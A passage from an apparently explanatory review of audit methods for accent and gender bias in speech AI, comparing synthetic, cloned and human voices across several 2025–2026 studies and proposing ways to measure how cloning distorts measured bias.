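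Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones*, measured how voice cloning changes a heavy accent. They used three systems to clone the voices of 40 Mandarin speakers, 20 with a standard accent and 20 with heavy regional accents. Each system received about 20 seconds of a person's speech and then produced sentences that the person had already recorded, so the researchers had human and cloned versions of the same words in what should have been the same voice.

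The 67 native listeners thought that clones of accented speakers resembled their originals less than clones of standard speakers did, and the difference was clear for two of the three systems. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speech. The researchers suggest that the systems had moved the accented speakers towards standard pronunciation. The recordings may also have contributed, because the accented speech came from a conversational collection and the standard speech from one made for training synthesisers. Cloning a person who mumbles in conversation could make the speech clearer without changing the accent.

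Either way, cloning helped one group more than the other, which can hide a bias. Suppose a dictation system gets 20 percent of words wrong for accented speakers and 5 percent for standard speakers. If cloning lowers these rates to 12 and 4 percent, an audit that uses clones measures a gap of 8 percentage points instead of the 15 that real speakers face.

Yang, Sun and colleagues used five speaker-recognition programs to measure the distance between each clone and its original. By three of these measures, accented clones were significantly further from their originals than the other group's clones were. But accented speakers also varied more from one of their own recordings to the next, and the difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers allowed for that. An auditor who relied on the adjusted distances would have concluded, contrary to the listeners' judgements, that cloning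 treats both groups alike.

### Default voices and traces of synthesis

Some synthesisers take a written description of how to speak instead of a preset voice. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee (2025) gave four versions of one such synthesiser, Parler-TTS, instructions such as "Act like a nurse" for 109 occupations. They generated 500 recordings per occupation and classified the gender of each voice. For comparison, they also used instructions without an occupation ("Act like a person") and no instruction at all. Even without an occupation, the models tended to produce voices of one gender.

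Compared with those defaults, prompts for fishermen, plumbers and mechanics produced more male voices, and prompts for nurses and midwives produced more female ones. Adding "paying attention to diversity" to the prompt reduced the imbalance for some occupations but increased or reversed it for others. An auditor who changes only the job in such a prompt may therefore change the speaker's gender as well.

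Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found a more extreme default in models that continue a recording. They gave each of four models a few seconds of speech to continue in the same voice. SpeechGPT always continued in one female voice, and the basic version of SpiritLM in one male voice, regardless of the original speaker. An auditor who used either model to generate speech would get the same voice from a man's recording and a woman's. Only VAE-GSLM reproduced distinct speakers, and it produced usable speech for just 53 percent of the prompts.

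When the two models that adapted to the speaker continued a breathy or creaky voice, the continuation also drifted towards an ordinary voice, more strongly for women than for men. A double rewrite would not remove a change that is stronger for one group than for another.

Classifiers can also detect synthetic speech from single consonants. Bhyravajjula, Pandey and Tang (2026), in *An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech*, trained classifiers to tell human from synthetic versions of each consonant, using recordings of 31 speakers and the output of 11 synthesis systems, three of which clone a voice. Their score is the chance that a classifier rates a random synthetic sound as more synthetic than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fricatives, the hissing sounds such as "s" and "f", scored 0.95 on average and nasals such as "m" scored 0.71. The cloning systems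 were no harder to detect, with 0.95 for fricatives.

An audited system could react to the same traces. If it handles synthetic speech badly, it may respond less to other features of the voice. The traces would also distort the comparison if they were stronger for one group. This could happen with gender, because women's "s" sounds tend to have more energy at high frequencies than men's. Bhyravajjula and colleagues set out to compare kinds of consonant, so their main results don't show whether the traces differ by gender. They also found that classifiers trained on one collection of recordings failed on another, so an auditor has to look for the traces in the audit's own files.

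### Repeating an audit with other voices

Audits that rely on synthetic speech sometimes repeat part of the test with more realistic voices. The most relevant example is in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, whose main dataset contains 11,200 spoken multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini synthesiser read them in English, Chinese and Korean, with one male and one female voice and the accent specified in the instructions. The researchers checked whether the words were accurate and intelligible.

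The researchers wanted to know whether a change of accent makes a model less sure of its answers. They measured how scattered the answers to a question are with

H = − sum of p × log₄(p) over the four options

where p is the share of answers that went to an option. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly. They then averaged the differences in H between accents. If H is 0.2 for the American voice, 0.3 for the British and 0.5 for the Indian, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the score is 0.2. The score shows that accent matters to a model, but not which accent does worse.

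They repeated the test with their clones of three real people. The table shows the scores for accent.

| Model | Synthesiser's own voices | Clones of real speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.096 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| Phi 4 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 0.125 | 0.027 |

The researchers conclude that the main trends and the ranking of the models stayed the same. For accent, that holds for four of the five models. The fifth, Gemma 3n E2B, went from the most sensitive to the least, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.1. Five models are too few to read much into that figure or to show that the ranking is stable. The ranking changed less when the researchers reordered the answer options, with a rank correlation of 0.7.

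The clones are still synthetic, and the results of Yang, Sun and colleagues suggest that cloning may weaken an accent, so the test is further from real speech than it might seem. The repeat also used only one person per accent, so any difference between the Indian and British clones could come from the accent or from other differences between the two people. It did not test gender.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, made the more direct swap, replacing synthetic voices with human ones. They studied models that judge how well a voice assistant responds. Each test kept the words the same and changed the emotion, for example from anger to sadness, so that a different reply became the right one. They generated the speech with an OpenAI synthesiser. For each item, they recorded whether the model could name the emotion, whether it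 could choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing, and whether it chose the right reply from the recording alone, giving eight combinations of success and failure.

When they replaced the synthetic recordings with the original human ones, the shares of these eight combinations stayed similar in size, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for every model. This is good evidence that the synthetic voices had not created the pattern of failures, but the pattern concerns emotion, and the models mostly did badly. Seven independent listeners chose the intended reply to the synthetic speech only 54 to 72 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A model that makes little use of tone will fail in much the same way on both kinds of recording. The result does not show whether a gap between accents or genders would stay the same size, and cloning's tendency to make accented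 speech clearer is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Audits with recorded people

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real speakers instead of generated voices. For gender, they used 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women, each speaking the same 12 neutrally worded sentences in six emotions. For accent, they used 406 second-language English speakers from the Speech Accent Archive, each reading the same paragraph. They gave the recordings to 12 models and asked for open-ended answers, including a short story, three suggested hobbies, an assessment of a job candidate, a casting memo and a profile of a luxury shopper. A language model then extracted attributes such as occupation from each answer, and a human annotator agreed with 97.2 percent of a sample of the extracted values.

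The bias score compares how often each attribute appears for each group. With two groups, it is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match the other's. The highest score for gender was 46, for the hobbies suggested by a model called DeSTA. It suggested yoga and cooking more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. By the researchers' formula, a score of 46 means the two distributions overlap by about 54 percent, although the researchers write that the distributions barely overlap at this level.

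Of the 60 combinations of model and task, 53 showed a significant difference by gender and 19 by accent, although the average scores for gender and accent were similar. As with the distribution measure in FOCUS, chance differences push the score up, especially when six groups share 406 recordings. Gemma 3n E2B's score of 16.4 for accent on hobbies was not significant, while Step-Audio-2-mini's score of 5.6 was.

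Real speakers, like the actors in early hiring experiments, differ in more than their gender. The usual synthetic audit has the same problem because it compares one male voice with one female voice, which can't show whether the result would hold for another pair. Lin, Hirota and colleagues used recordings from 91 actors, which at least allow an estimate of how much speakers vary. They randomly reassigned the actors to the two gender groups 10,000 times and counted how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. They shuffled actors rather than recordings because each actor supplied about 80 recordings, and treating these as independent would overstate the evidence. This test is impossible with one voice per gender, because there are only two ways to assign the labels and both give a gap of the same size.

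Shuffling deals with chance differences between speakers but not with systematic ones. If the Korean speakers had studied English for longer than the Arabic speakers, or had recorded themselves with better microphones, the resulting difference would count as an effect of accent. As a check, the accent test was repeated on a second collection, in which 24 speakers with a partly different set of first languages each read the same 400 sentences. It ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

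Scores were lowest for the assessment of job candidates, with an average of 1.9 for gender. This is weak evidence that the models would treat job applicants fairly, because the "interview response" was an actor's neutral sentence and most models gave everyone a middling assessment.

*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) combines human and synthetic voices in a single audit. Its 1,370 recordings pair each man with a woman who speaks the same words and has a similar age and accent. The researchers asked eight models which of two terms described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". The odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stereotypically male profession were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the model received the same words as text, with a typically male or female name in front,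 the ratio was about 1.3.

The researchers conclude that voice amplifies discrimination, but it may also just be a clearer signal of gender, since a name appears once while the recordings average 12 seconds. Asking the model for the speaker's gender in both conditions would help to separate the two explanations. When the team asked this about the recordings, Llama-Omni was right 36 percent of the time and Voxtral 53.5 percent, and neither showed significant bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most biased model, was right 99 percent of the time. Finding no significant bias in a model that can't tell men's voices from women's is weak evidence of how it would treat people whose gender it recognised.

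Holtermann and colleagues also found that altering the pitch of voices changed how strongly the models made stereotyped associations, although a low pitch can suggest age or authority as well as gender.

### When the words and the voice disagree

These audits keep the words neutral so that only the voice can affect the results. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) varied both the words and the voice. A language model wrote first-person passages about stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics, without any word that revealed the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice read every passage in English, Spanish and Mandarin, which gave 180 recordings. The researchers then asked five speech models to identify the speaker's gender.

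Speech synthesisers can read a passage about nurseries more softly than one about engines, in which case the voice would carry the stereotype as well as the text. Liu and colleagues checked for this before they tested any model. Two gender classifiers identified the intended gender in all 180 recordings, and the topic had no significant effect on their main measure of how feminine a voice sounded.

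The table shows how often each model named the wrong gender.

| Model | Words fit the voice | Neutral words | Words clash, English | Words clash, Spanish | Words clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio (OpenAI) | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live (Google) | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
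| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The paper's headline error rates, 90 percent when words and voice clash and 2 percent when they agree, are for gpt-audio, the worst of the five models. Kimi-Audio made no mistakes on clashing recordings in English or Spanish. Liu and colleagues argue that the low error rates when words and voice agree show that the models had detected the voice and let the words override it when the two clashed. But a model that ignored the voice and guessed from the words would also be right whenever the two agree.

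The neutral passages are a better test. Each exists in both a male and a female voice, so a model that ignored the voice would be wrong about half the time. GLM-4-Voice was wrong on 48 percent. Gemini was wrong on only 3 percent, so it could tell the voices apart, and its errors on about 42 percent of clashing recordings are cases where the words overrode the voice. gpt-audio was wrong on 29 percent and seems to have used the voice only weakly. OpenAI's safeguards may be part of the reason, because GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to state a speaker's gender when Holtermann and colleagues asked. A model trained not to judge gender by voice might rely on the words if it has to answer in a single word.

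Liu and colleagues want a model's answer to stay the same when only the topic changes. They don't want models to get better at classifying gender, which they note has a history of harming transgender and non-binary people. The topic also influenced the models without a direct question. When they had to summarise a passage in the third person, the models were more likely to write "she" if the topic was stereotypically feminine.

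Another common check is to ask a model to repeat a passage aloud and see whether its output voice becomes more feminine for feminine topics. It would have missed these effects, because all five models answer in a fixed voice. Liu and colleagues found no reliable drift, and the design of three of the models made drift impossible.

Passages labeled "neutral" also need to be tested on the audited system. A panel of language models rated how stereotyped each passage was, and one person screened the results. A passage that these raters find neutral may still suggest a man to the audited system, and some systems assume a man when nothing suggests otherwise. For example, when the models in this study paraphrased Mandarin passages, they sometimes wrote the masculine form of a pronoun that sounds the same for both genders. An auditor can give the system only the written passage, ask for the speaker's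 gender many times, and keep only the passages for which the answers split about evenly.

Even then, neutral scripts show only how a voice affects the system when the words give no hint about the speaker, whereas real callers talk about their work and families. A system like gpt-audio is most likely to misdescribe speakers such as male nurses and female mechanics, and an audit limited to neutral scripts would leave them out.

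### Which checks reach the demographic contrast

Three of these audits repeated a test with a second set of voices.

| Audit | First voices | Second voices | Contrast that the repeat covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* | Synthetic | Clones of three people | Accent |
| Miller and colleagues | Synthetic | Human | Emotion |
| Lin, Hirota and colleagues | Human | Other humans | Accent |

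Two of the three cover a demographic contrast, which is accent in both, and none covers gender. The only one that compares human with synthetic speech concerns emotion. There is some reason to expect results to depend on the voice used. In *Do bias benchmarks generalise?* (2026), which Liu and colleagues cite, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely found that multiple-choice tests of gender bias don't carry over to other voices and formats.

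The materials for a direct comparison on accent already exist. Yang, Sun and colleagues have human and cloned versions of the same sentences from 20 accented and 20 standard speakers. An auditor could give both versions to a dictation system or a hiring model and calculate

distortion = gap between the groups on clones − gap between the groups on human recordings

A result near zero would support using clones for that system and that accent. For the dictation system imagined earlier, the distortion would be 8 − 15 = −7 points, so an audit using clones would miss nearly half of the bias. The Speech Accent Archive would allow the same test in English, because Michel and colleagues cloned speakers from it and Lin, Hirota and colleagues ran their audit on its recordings.

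Gender needs a different design, because nobody has a recording of the same person as a man and as a woman. An auditor could convert a male actor's sentences to a woman's voice and to another man's voice. The second conversion serves as a baseline, much as a paraphrase does for text, because it changes the speaker and adds the converter's flaws but keeps the gender the same. Repeating this with many target voices, and with female actors as the source, would show whether changing the gender shifts the system's output further, or more consistently in one direction, than changing only the speaker.
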